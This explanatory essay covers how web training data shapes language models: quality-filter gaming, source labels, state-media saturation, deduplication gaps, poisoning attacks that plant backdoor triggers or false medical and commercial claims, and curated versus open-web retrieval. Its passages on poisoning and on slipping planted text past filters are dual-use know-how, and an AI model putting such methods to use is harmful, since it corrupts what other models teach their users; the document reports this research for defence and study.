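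Many builders now use classifiers that score pages for educational value. A large language model grades a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and a model small enough to run on the whole web learns to imitate the grades. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three of these classifiers on 100,000 web pages. They told another model to rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia, keeping the information and changing only the presentation. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a pass mark of 3, roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the pages went from rejection to acceptance, depending on the classifier.

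The percentages are approximate because the rewriting model may have altered some content despite its instructions. But average scores from FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier, rose in all 26 subject areas. The large model's grades seem to be partly at fault. On 100 pages, chosen from those whose scores had changed most, human annotators gave grades that were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. Someone could exploit this weakness to plant a false claim in a training corpus by writing in the style of an encyclopedia.

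A filter can still improve a model without recognising good text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the benefit of quality filtering to the bad text it removes, since the remaining text does not particularly resemble the examples of quality. One classifier in the paper learned to score short texts higher because its good examples happened to be short. Such a filter may be adequate for removing spam, but its high scores are a poor reason to repeat a page seven times during training.

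### Putting the source back into the text

After this filtering, builders normally train on the text without the publisher's name. Some researchers have tried leaving the name in, partly hoping that a model will learn which sources to trust.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether training can make a model give some sources more weight than others. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on text that used them. Some training sentences stated who an alias stood for, and each of these began with one of two meaningless tags. Sentences with one tag, the reliable one, always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, such as one saying that xyz was a queen, while sentences with the other, unreliable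 tag never did.

In a second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions or answers. It then answered questions about the new people better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag, though nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. The model had apparently learned in the first stage to absorb more from definitions with that tag, which the researchers call implicit meta-learning. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs, and was larger in bigger models.

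The same experiments reproduced a familiar failure of centralised trust. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed that source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones. On one test, the model also learned more from a tag it had never seen than from the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. The experiments used artificial data, and nobody has shown that a commercial model has learned to rank real newspapers in this way.

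On real web text, the clearest benefit of source names is faster learning. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched a standard one on average with 33 per cent less data. Replacing each site's name with a random string worked equally well.

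The experiment with scrambled names does not settle whether reputation played a part. Krasheninnikov's tags were random strings too, and the model still learned which one to rely on. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to prioritise useful sites or the labels only help it organise what it reads.

A site's name can also change how a trained model answers. On a test of common-sense questions, Gao and colleagues' model scored 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia site before each question and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. They also improved results on common-knowledge questions by using the address of a site they had invented, factquizmaster.com. The name evidently leads the model to answer in the way it associates with such sites, though no publisher has checked the answer.

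Later work suggests that labels have to be specific. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as it otherwise did after 100 billion, while quality scores and broad topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also found that only fine-grained labels speed up training. For news text, *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping details of origin brings a modest but consistent benefit. Most of it comes from the web address, which can reveal both the outlet and its country. Labels may also have a drawback. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels became worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short extract. The practice has still spread to large models. *Step 3.5 Flash*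 (2026) describes one whose builders put the content type, language, subject and source before each training text.

In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) provide the most direct evidence on truthfulness. They labelled each document by source type, content type and how long its information was likely to stay valid. They then tested a 1.6-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 36.61 with no label before the question, 34.75 with a label for a personal opinion of passing interest, and 40.39 with a label for an official list of frequently asked questions.

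Those labels changed the type of content and its lifespan as well as the source, so the source may not explain the whole effect. When Li and colleagues left source labels out of training, the model's average score on ten tests fell only from 53.48 to 53.43.

### Which publishers let crawlers in

Weights and labels can only help a publisher if its pages are in the corpus. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask specific crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but earlier research found that the major AI crawlers generally follow these requests.

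*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. In May 2025, 60.0 per cent of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23 per cent in September 2023.

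Some of the crawlers in that count fetch pages for search, not training. The numbers for Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, are more relevant to a corpus like Olmo 3's. In May 2025, 48.3 per cent of reputable sites and 3.1 per cent of misinformation sites asked it not to crawl them. If every site had the same amount of text and CCBot obeyed every request, these requests would cut the ratio of reputable to misinformation text in new crawls by nearly half.

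The effect on training is unknown because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine training sets. Pages from earlier crawls remain in the archive, and a publisher that bars crawlers may license its articles to a developer instead. Some sites also refuse to serve a page when a crawler identifies itself, but the gap between reputable and misinformation sites is much smaller for this kind of blocking. About a quarter of each group refused ClaudeBot, the crawler of the AI company Anthropic, while 18.0 per cent of reputable sites and 10.2 per cent of misinformation sites refused a second crawler associated with the company. Developers can filter out known misinformation sites after a crawl, but filtering cannot add reporting that the crawler did not collect.

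### A small editing campaign on Wikipedia

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines whether a handful of volunteers could influence language models by editing Wikipedia. It focuses on the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group that adds sourced material on animal welfare to articles about companies, politicians and related subjects, and that had made 125 edits on 115 pages. According to the study, the edits are factual, comply with Wikipedia's policies and have survived ordinary editorial review.

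The researchers used two methods of attribution, which estimate how much a document affects a model's predictions. The first, TrackStar, gives a document a high score for a question if training on each would adjust the model's parameters in similar directions. The test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 36 pairs of passages. Each pair came from one Wikipedia article, with an animal-welfare section from the campaign and a section on something else, such as the company's history.

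For 80 questions about animal welfare, the campaign's sections made up 68 per cent of the five highest-scoring passages, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, they made up 52 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance, so the sections did not score well on animal welfare merely because they were longer or better written.

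The second method, MAGIC, works backwards through a training run to estimate how the model's predictions would change if one document were missing. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 passages from the campaign and 118 random passages from Wikipedia, and repeated the run with the documents in five different orders. Each time, all ten of the most influential documents for the animal-welfare questions came from the campaign, compared with four to six of the top ten for the other questions. Passages with concrete, dated details, such as a supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027, tended to rank highest, while brief statements of a politician's position did not.

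The last experiment compared two fine-tuned models, one trained on the campaign's passages and one on the random passages. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. On animal-welfare text, the first model had a perplexity of 8.4, 32 per cent lower than the second model's 12.4. The original model, before fine-tuning, had 11.9. On the random passages, the model trained on them had 11.4 and the other had 16.1. The study's summary describes the animal-welfare text as held out from training, but its description of the method mentions no separate test set.

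These results show that text about animal welfare affects models' predictions about animal welfare. They are much weaker evidence about this particular campaign, because the comparison passages were about other subjects. Animal-welfare text by anyone else might have scored just as well, and Brazilek and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. They also measured how well small models predict text, not what a chatbot tells its users. They work with animal-welfare research organisations, and Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, so they are not neutral observers.

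Their argument that the effect carries over to the largest models is the weakest part. They estimate that it would shrink only two- to fivefold, partly because, they say, every known training mixture gives Wikipedia extra weight, but Olmo 3's main mix does not. The estimate also starts from a model trained on about a trillion tokens, whereas the MAGIC results come from fine-tuning on 236 documents, half of them from the campaign. In Olmo 3's mix, the same passages would be among 4.2 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, which together supply 0.04 per cent of the tokens, and any edit after March 2023 would be missing. The campaign may well have had some influence on subjects that few other pages cover, but the study does not measure how much.

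### The capture of the Croatian Wikipedia

The animal-welfare editors worked under rules that let anyone challenge or remove their additions, but on the Croatian Wikipedia a small group of administrators took control of the rules. According to *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Mako Hill, 2024), the group held control from at least 2011 to 2020. It introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and it reversed the changes of editors who objected or blocked those editors. Between 2017 and 2020, the edition described Jasenovac, a concentration and extermination camp run by Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War, as a "collection and labor camp".

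Kharazian and colleagues interviewed people from several parts of the Wikipedia community to find out why the Serbian edition had largely escaped a takeover like the Croatian one, despite facing similar pressures. An early Serbian organiser had offered administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month. Those who stayed for two months were offered the power to appoint other administrators. This produced a large leadership with mixed political views. On the Croatian edition, one administrator was for a time practically the only active person with the power to appoint others. The group in control there made its decisions in private chats and gave its allies the job of investigating fake accounts. It also used fake accounts to rig elections. The Serbian edition made this harder by requiring voters to have a record of recent edits.

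Interviews about two editions cannot prove which of these differences mattered most. The Serbian edition also had more speakers to draw on, about 7.3 million compared with 4.9 million. But the accounts agree that correction failed when editors who noticed the bias had no independent body within the edition to appeal to, and many left.

A corpus builder who gives weight to "Wikipedia" as a publisher does not distinguish between these situations. Olmo 3's training data avoided this problem because it included only English-language editions. A builder who copied the Croatian edition in 2018 for a multilingual model would have kept its description of Jasenovac after new administrators began to repair the site, and a source label would have identified the text as Wikipedia's.

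## How coordinated text from the open web enters training

Developers who train a model on billions of web pages cannot check each page. Millions of people wrote those pages and made different mistakes, so developers have to hope that the mistakes cancel out and leave the truth as the most common answer.

A model can favour the correct answer even when most pages are wrong, if their errors are spread widely enough. Suppose 100 pages answer a question, 20 of them correctly, and the other 80 are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 20 per cent and each wrong one 8 per cent, so its best guess is right. But if the 80 pages all give the same wrong answer, the model gives that answer a probability of 80 per cent, and its best guess is wrong.

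Training might also favour the truth even when correct and incorrect answers are equally common, because correct answers often follow rules that a model can learn, and random errors do not. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with 5,000 maths problems. Each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solutions 50 per cent of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59 per cent. When the errors all followed the same false rule, the figure was 48.8 per cent, or 49.3 per cent when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

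Smaller models showed no preference for the truth even against random errors. Training did favor the correct solutions over one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov cannot fully explain why. The preference for truth may also be weaker for facts that a model can't work out for itself, such as the number of Saturn's moons. Still, the experiment suggests that training gives a model little protection against an error that many pages repeat consistently.

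### Chinese state media in a training corpus

In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department sometimes scripts articles that many newspapers then publish, which produces very consistent text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this system in AI models. They used about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this material state-coordinated media.

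They compared it with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus based on Common Crawl. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to score at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that in 86 per cent of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other judged that this was true of 95 per cent.

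About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the corpus, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate ranged from 3.3 to 24 per cent among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, and was close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather.

Most of the 3.1 million matches share only some passages with a state news article, and many are web pages that combine several unrelated texts. Crawlers do collect the scripted articles themselves, but Waight and colleagues think the matches more often come from official wording that has spread across the Chinese internet. Only 12.2 per cent of the matches came from a known government or news site, though this is probably an underestimate because the researchers' list was missing some such sites. The ten sites with the most matches, which include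 those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, together supply less than 1 per cent of the total, so a builder could not remove this text by blocking a few sites.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what the companies' models had memorised. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it completed the phrase almost word for word. The models did so for 3 to almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. Some phrases are official slogans, which foreign newspapers and critics also quote. The test is therefore good evidence that the models saw the wording in training, but weaker evidence about which publishers it came from.

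Neither result shows that this text changes a model's answers, so the researchers tested this by continuing the pre-training of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted but still state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese pages from CulturaX. They then gave all three the same English-language training in following instructions.

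After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China more favourably to the government than the original model did in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Training on the other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary pages answered that it was, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

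This is the only one of the six studies that directly shows what training on the text causes, because the researchers controlled the training text for each version of the model. The experiment may overstate the effect on commercial models. Llama 2's training data included little other Chinese text to offset the articles, and the researchers added them at the end of pre-training, when text tends to have a stronger effect. Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

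### The same question in two languages

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model with the state-coordinated text removed, so Waight and colleagues tested for the text's influence indirectly, by comparing models' answers in Chinese and English. A model draws more heavily on Chinese training text when it answers in Chinese, so any influence of the Chinese state should be stronger in those answers.

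They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that the judges could not tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants then chose the answer more favourable to the government or country in question. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China, but only 52.8 per cent of the time for questions about other countries, which is close to chance. When a language model judged answers to the questions about China, the figure was 84 per cent for GPT-4o's answers and 88 per cent for Claude Opus's, higher than for the smaller models from the same companies. The gap also appeared in a separate study that used real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

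These comparisons show that the language of a question affects the answer, but they don't show that state media are the reason. People who write in Chinese might view China more favourably without any direction from the state. The Llama experiment makes state media a more plausible explanation, because scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text.

The last study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. It compared models' answers in that language with their answers in English. Answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country's government where press freedom ranked lower. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it is not simply that models are more positive about everything in those languages.

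This result is correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. For example, people there may avoid criticising the government online even when nobody scripts what they write, which would still be an effect of political control, but not of coordinated news.

These tests used models from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the main tests with models from 2026 and published the results on a companion website. Across 38 countries, the less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its national language tended to be (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed the state's phrases much more often than the older ones had. The pattern therefore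 persists in newer models, although even a correlation this strong doesn't establish its cause.

All these tests measure how favourable an answer is, not whether it is accurate.

### Many official outlets with one origin

Centralised trust and distributed verification both fail in this case. A builder who prefers government sites and established newspapers would select more of the coordinated text. Official government and court domains already supply 1.65 per cent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, compared with 0.04 per cent from Wikipedia. These publishers also use their real identities, so checking them against a registry of owners, which would expose a Sybil attack, would reveal nothing false.

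Counting sources doesn't help either. A newspaper that has to print a script, true or false, is a blind follower in Goldman's sense, so a hundred such newspapers provide no more evidence than one. The only evidence is the script itself, and its value depends on how likely the department would be to issue it if it were false.

Censorship makes the count even more misleading. If a hundred uncensored newspapers report a claim and none disputes it, the lack of dissent is some evidence that the claim is true, but it is no evidence if the state removes articles that dispute the claim. State outlets also often leave their articles free to read while many reputable news sites bar AI crawlers, which adds to the imbalance.

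Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that has little other text online and few speakers outside one country. Institutions other than governments can meet these conditions, and the text they publish can be true. The researchers found signs of a similar effect in a small study of official vaccination schedules, for which a health ministry presumably wants a single coordinated message. If that message is correct, repeating it helps the model learn it.

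### What removing duplicates catches

Removing duplicates did not solve the problem, even though so many of these pages repeat each other. CulturaX still contained the 3.1 million matches after deduplication.

Part of the reason is how such filters measure similarity. The usual filter for near-copies divides the number of word sequences that two documents share by the number of different sequences in the two documents combined. If two 1,000-word pages share one 250-word passage, about a quarter of the five-word sequences on each page also occur on the other, which is enough for Waight and colleagues to count the pages as a match. But only 14 per cent of the different sequences on the two pages combined occur on both, so a filter designed to remove nearly identical pages would keep them.

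A stricter method removes repeated passages inside documents, typically those of at least 50 tokens. It works well against exact copying, and according to *Merlin* (2026), which reviews earlier research, it reduced word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. The same research found that exact duplicates made up 6.7 per cent of a general web corpus and 18.6 per cent of a corpus of news, where agencies supply the same stories to many outlets.

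Changing a few words can also be enough to get past this method. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) wanted to help authors find out whether developers had trained on their books. They inserted 100-token sequences into public-domain books, ten times each, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They tested whether the model's predictions revealed which sequences it had seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect detection. Ten exact copies scored 0.90. When the copies each differed from the original by four tokens, the score was 0.87, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. The model had evidently combined the altered copies almost as if they were identical.

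Varied documents also worked best when Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts, although accepting a claim is different from memorising a sequence. Deduplication mainly removes exact repetition, so a campaign can escape it by putting the same message into many different articles.

Some builders also use another language model to find and remove documents that are too similar in meaning. This could catch paraphrases, but it could also delete real corroboration. If five astronomers observe the same moon and each writes a short report, the reports will have nearly the same meaning. A filter based only on the text cannot distinguish these independent reports from copies.

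### Text that someone plants on purpose

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been unintentional. Other researchers have studied data poisoning, in which someone deliberately puts text or images into a training set to change a model's behaviour.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two weaknesses in well-known training sets. One affects some large image collections that consist only of web addresses and captions, from which each developer downloads the pictures later. These collections in effect approve an address but not its contents, so if a site's owner lets its domain expire, a buyer can change what later developers receive. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two popular collections.

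The other weakness concerned Wikipedia, which regularly publishes complete copies of its articles. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but the copying schedule was predictable, so someone could time a false edit so that it was copied before anyone corrected it. The researchers proposed copying articles in a random order or holding back recent changes until editors had time to correct them. For the image collections, they recommended digital fingerprints that show whether a file has changed, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted them.

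Carlini and colleagues also concluded that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would make up about 0.27 per cent of one open training corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) cite this estimate in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, but report that some attacks need far less text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

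The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens. *Gaperon* (2025) reports a similar result with harmless triggers that make a model switch languages. The triggers worked more than 89 per cent of the time in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and more than 98 per cent in models with 8 and 24 billion.

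The finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a hidden trigger doesn't mean that 250 web pages could teach a model that Saturn has 500 moons. A trigger phrase can be a string that appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no amount of clean text contradicts the poisoned documents. But a false claim about a well-known fact competes with every page that states the fact correctly. If 10,000 pages give the right answer and 250 give the same wrong one, the wrong answer appears on only 2.4 per cent of the pages. A corpus ten times as large would probably contain many more correct pages, which would shrink that share further.

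Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers survive post-training, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect of a different trigger.

### How much false text it takes to change a belief

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, directly tested whether false training text changes a model's beliefs. They continued training models with up to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of the text that gave a false answer. When 10 per cent was false, the models preferred the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. When half was false, they did so 27 to 33 per cent of the time, and when at least 90 per cent was false, they did so more than 55 per cent of the time. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly replaced one definite answer with another.

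The proportion of false text mattered a great deal here, but it was the proportion of text about these particular facts, not of a whole training corpus. Reaching 50 per cent would be extremely difficult on a subject that thousands of publishers cover, while on an obscure one it might take only a few pages.

The amount also depends on how much planted text survives the builder's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this for reader comments on other people's websites. They inserted text into saved copies of web pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the copies through filters from Olmo 3's data pipeline. About 3.4 per cent of the pages in their sample had comments. When they replaced those comments with planted text, 72 per cent of it survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of the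 resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13 per cent of all pages.

Graf and colleagues note that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data. But it is an upper limit, since an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments to reach it. Removing duplicate documents did not change the result, presumably because the pages around the comments were all different. When the researchers had a language model rewrite web pages to produce new training text, about two-thirds of the planted claims survived in different words.

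To measure the effect on models, they trained several with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Pfizer over Moderna. When this text made up 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7 per cent of comparisons, compared with 52.5 per cent for a model trained without it. After both models were trained on clean examples to follow instructions, the gap fell from about 11 percentage points to 2, which may be mostly noise. The larger models generally kept less of the effect than the smaller ones.

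The influence of scripted news on Llama 2 did survive such training. That model was ten times as large and was trained on the articles at the end of pre-training. The researchers then gave it instructions in English but tested it mainly in Chinese. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. Post-training may protect a model well in English but much less in other languages, which would fit the results from the 37 countries, but neither study tested this.

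### False medical text and possible defences

False text can do more direct harm in medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used open training corpus, by replacing some of its text with medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the lead author's institution, corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the corruption.

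Text that makes up only 0.001 per cent of a corpus may still affect what a model believes, because its influence probably depends on its share of the text on the same subject. The supplement by Alber and colleagues shows that the names of specific medications are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, so a small part of the whole corpus could be a large part of what it contains about one drug. Modern corpora are also larger, so 0.001 per cent of Olmo 3's main mix would be about 59 million tokens, roughly 140 times as many as in the 250 documents that planted a trigger. Whether larger corpora are safer depends on whether planting a false medical claim takes a fixed number of documents, a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed share of the text on its subject, and nobody has established which.

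Defences can act before or after training. Before training, Graf and colleagues suggest that builders remove reader comments or filter them separately from the main text of a page. Builders could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier. These measures would make it harder for text planted on other people's sites to enter training, but they would not stop text that Chinese state media publish on their own pages. They would also remove some useful material, since a correction to an article sometimes appears first in the comments.

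Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers instead, by comparing its medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, an article on the technology site Hackster, reports that this method could catch about 90% of the harmful content. The method still relies on centralised trust, now applied to the finished answer, because it depends on the database's curators. If they have not yet added a new drug, the check cannot confirm a correct statement about it.

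## Searching an approved collection or the open web

When a curated database has no entry for a new drug, a web search would probably find a page about it, but someone selling the drug might have written that page. Any system that looks up documents before it answers faces a similar trade-off, and there are several compromises between using only an approved collection and searching the open web.

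### How a question becomes a cited answer

Suppose a service has an approved collection of a few hundred articles. Before anyone asks a question, a program called an encoder converts each article into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the encoder converts it too. The system then compares the question's list $q$ with each article's list $d$, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

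$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The search system takes the few articles closest to the question, numbers them and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model writes an answer and cites the articles by number. The search returns the closest articles even if nothing in the collection deals with the question, so the model also has to detect when they don't help.

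Open web search leaves more decisions to the model. According to Microsoft's *Web search*, a guide for developers, the model first decides whether to search. If it does, it writes its own queries, and OpenAI's *Web search* explains that a reasoning model can refine them as it reads the results. Anthropic says a model typically runs one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. The model then writes its answer with links to the pages it used, which no curator has seen beforehand.

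### Filters, boosts and instructions

A hard filter combines the two designs by searching the web but keeping only results from listed sites, or dropping results from blocked ones. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lets developers set either kind of list, and OpenAI's version accepts up to 100 approved domains, according to documentation from the software company LangChain. Blocked sites may still get through. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that they appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests.

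A ranking boost is a gentler way to favour approved publishers, because a much more relevant page from another site can still rank higher. Suppose a search engine scores pages for relevance and multiplies the score of any approved site by 1.5. An approved page with a score of 0.6 rises to 0.9 and overtakes a blog post with 0.8. But an approved page that barely touches on the question, with a score of 0.3, rises only to 0.45 and stays behind the blog post.

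The easiest option is for the builder to add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each question. The sentence tells the model to prefer certain sites, but nothing forces the model to comply.

### What each design could answer

The University of Iceland runs Evrópuvefur, an independent, state-funded service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. It had been mostly inactive since 2013 and was preparing to reopen before the referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU. Before the relaunch, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models on 287 questions twice, once using the service's archive and once using the open web. The archive held about 670 relevant articles, which experts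 had written between 2011 and 2013 and nobody had updated since.

Five reviewers made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

| | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 262 | 187 |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Evaluations in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
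| *Of those evaluations:* factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Relevant sources | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

The two percentages for flagged sources measure different faults. The archive's articles had already passed editorial review, so reviewers could flag them only as outdated. Reviewers could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and 87 of the 110 flags on web pages were for untrustworthiness.

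The flags were objections to individual sources, and they do not show that 35 per cent of the web answers were wrong. The web answers cited 5.8 sources on average, and reviewers flagged about 10 per cent of all citations. In their comments, reviewers most often complained that a page came from a partisan outlet, was an opinion piece, or reported second-hand what a primary source could have supplied. Six comments objected to Wikipedia.

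The gap in coverage is much clearer. Of the 179 questions for which reviewers assessed both answers, the web alone answered 82 and the archive alone answered 8. Much of this gap must come from the archive's age, since articles from 2013 cannot describe a debate in 2026. An up-to-date collection would have done better, but someone would have to pay experts to write for it.

The web also produced more usable answers by a stricter standard that excludes answers with flagged sources. About 65 per cent of its answers had no flagged source, and about 93 per cent of those addressed the question, so roughly 60 in 100 met both conditions, compared with at most 48 or 49 for the archive. But a member of the public could not have picked out those 60, because web answers with flagged sources were not significantly worse than the others in fluency, scope or freedom from fabrication. The archive's failures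 were easy to spot, because 87 per cent of them included a statement that the model's material did not contain enough information.

The reviewers were social science students with a background in European affairs, and they could see which design had produced each answer. Most answers had only one reviewer. Two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers, too few to establish whether they would generally agree about what is trustworthy. A language model generated the questions, so questions from the public might suit the archive better or worse than these did.

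### How far an instruction moves citations

The 35 per cent is more surprising because the prompt already included instructions to prefer a long list of trusted sites and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan pages. To measure the list's effect, Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions twice more, once with the instructions on choosing sources and once without them. Listed sites received 21 per cent of 1,183 citations with the instructions and 12 per cent of 1,330 without them. The list seems to have influenced the model's choice of sources without strictly limiting it.

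Following the list more closely would not necessarily have helped, however. The list includes the European Commission, Iceland's parliament and Reuters, but omits RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The study also left Evrópuvefur's own archive off the list so that it could test the rest of the web. Used as a hard filter, the list would have removed RÚV as well as the partisan sites that reviewers disliked.

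The original web answers did not cite RÚV in any of the 287 cases. The list does not seem to explain this, because in the follow-up experiment RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it. Útvarp Saga, the outlet that drew the most flags in the original answers, received only 10 in each run. The follow-up used the same model, questions and search tool, but it asked for citations in a structured format instead of a free-text list of references, and it took place a few days apart from the original run. Einarsson and colleagues cannot say which difference mattered. A builder who checks a system's sources in one configuration can't assume that the result holds in another, even with the same prompt.

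### When the collection already contains the verdict

An approved collection performed far better in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims on a six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", used by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. They scored the models by macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, gives each of the six labels equal weight and penalises both missed and misapplied labels.

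Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. When the researchers gave the models summaries of the PolitiFact articles that most resembled each claim, scores rose by 233 per cent on average, and the best reached 0.90.

But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the collection covered practically every claim in the test. When the system retrieved six summaries, they included the one about the claim being tested 98 per cent of the time. The model mostly had to recognise the right summary and copy its label. That is useful when a politician repeats a claim that someone has already checked. The experiment didn't measure how well a model would judge a new claim from good evidence, though the phrase "curated context" might suggest that it did. It also scored answers by their agreement with PolitiFact, so a model that repeated a mistaken verdict would have been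 marked correct.

The Icelandic archive lacked the material for about half the questions, while the PolitiFact collection held the official answer to nearly all of them. The coverage of an approved collection built for a new purpose will probably fall between the two. Before launch, its builders can estimate that coverage by checking how many real questions the collection answers.

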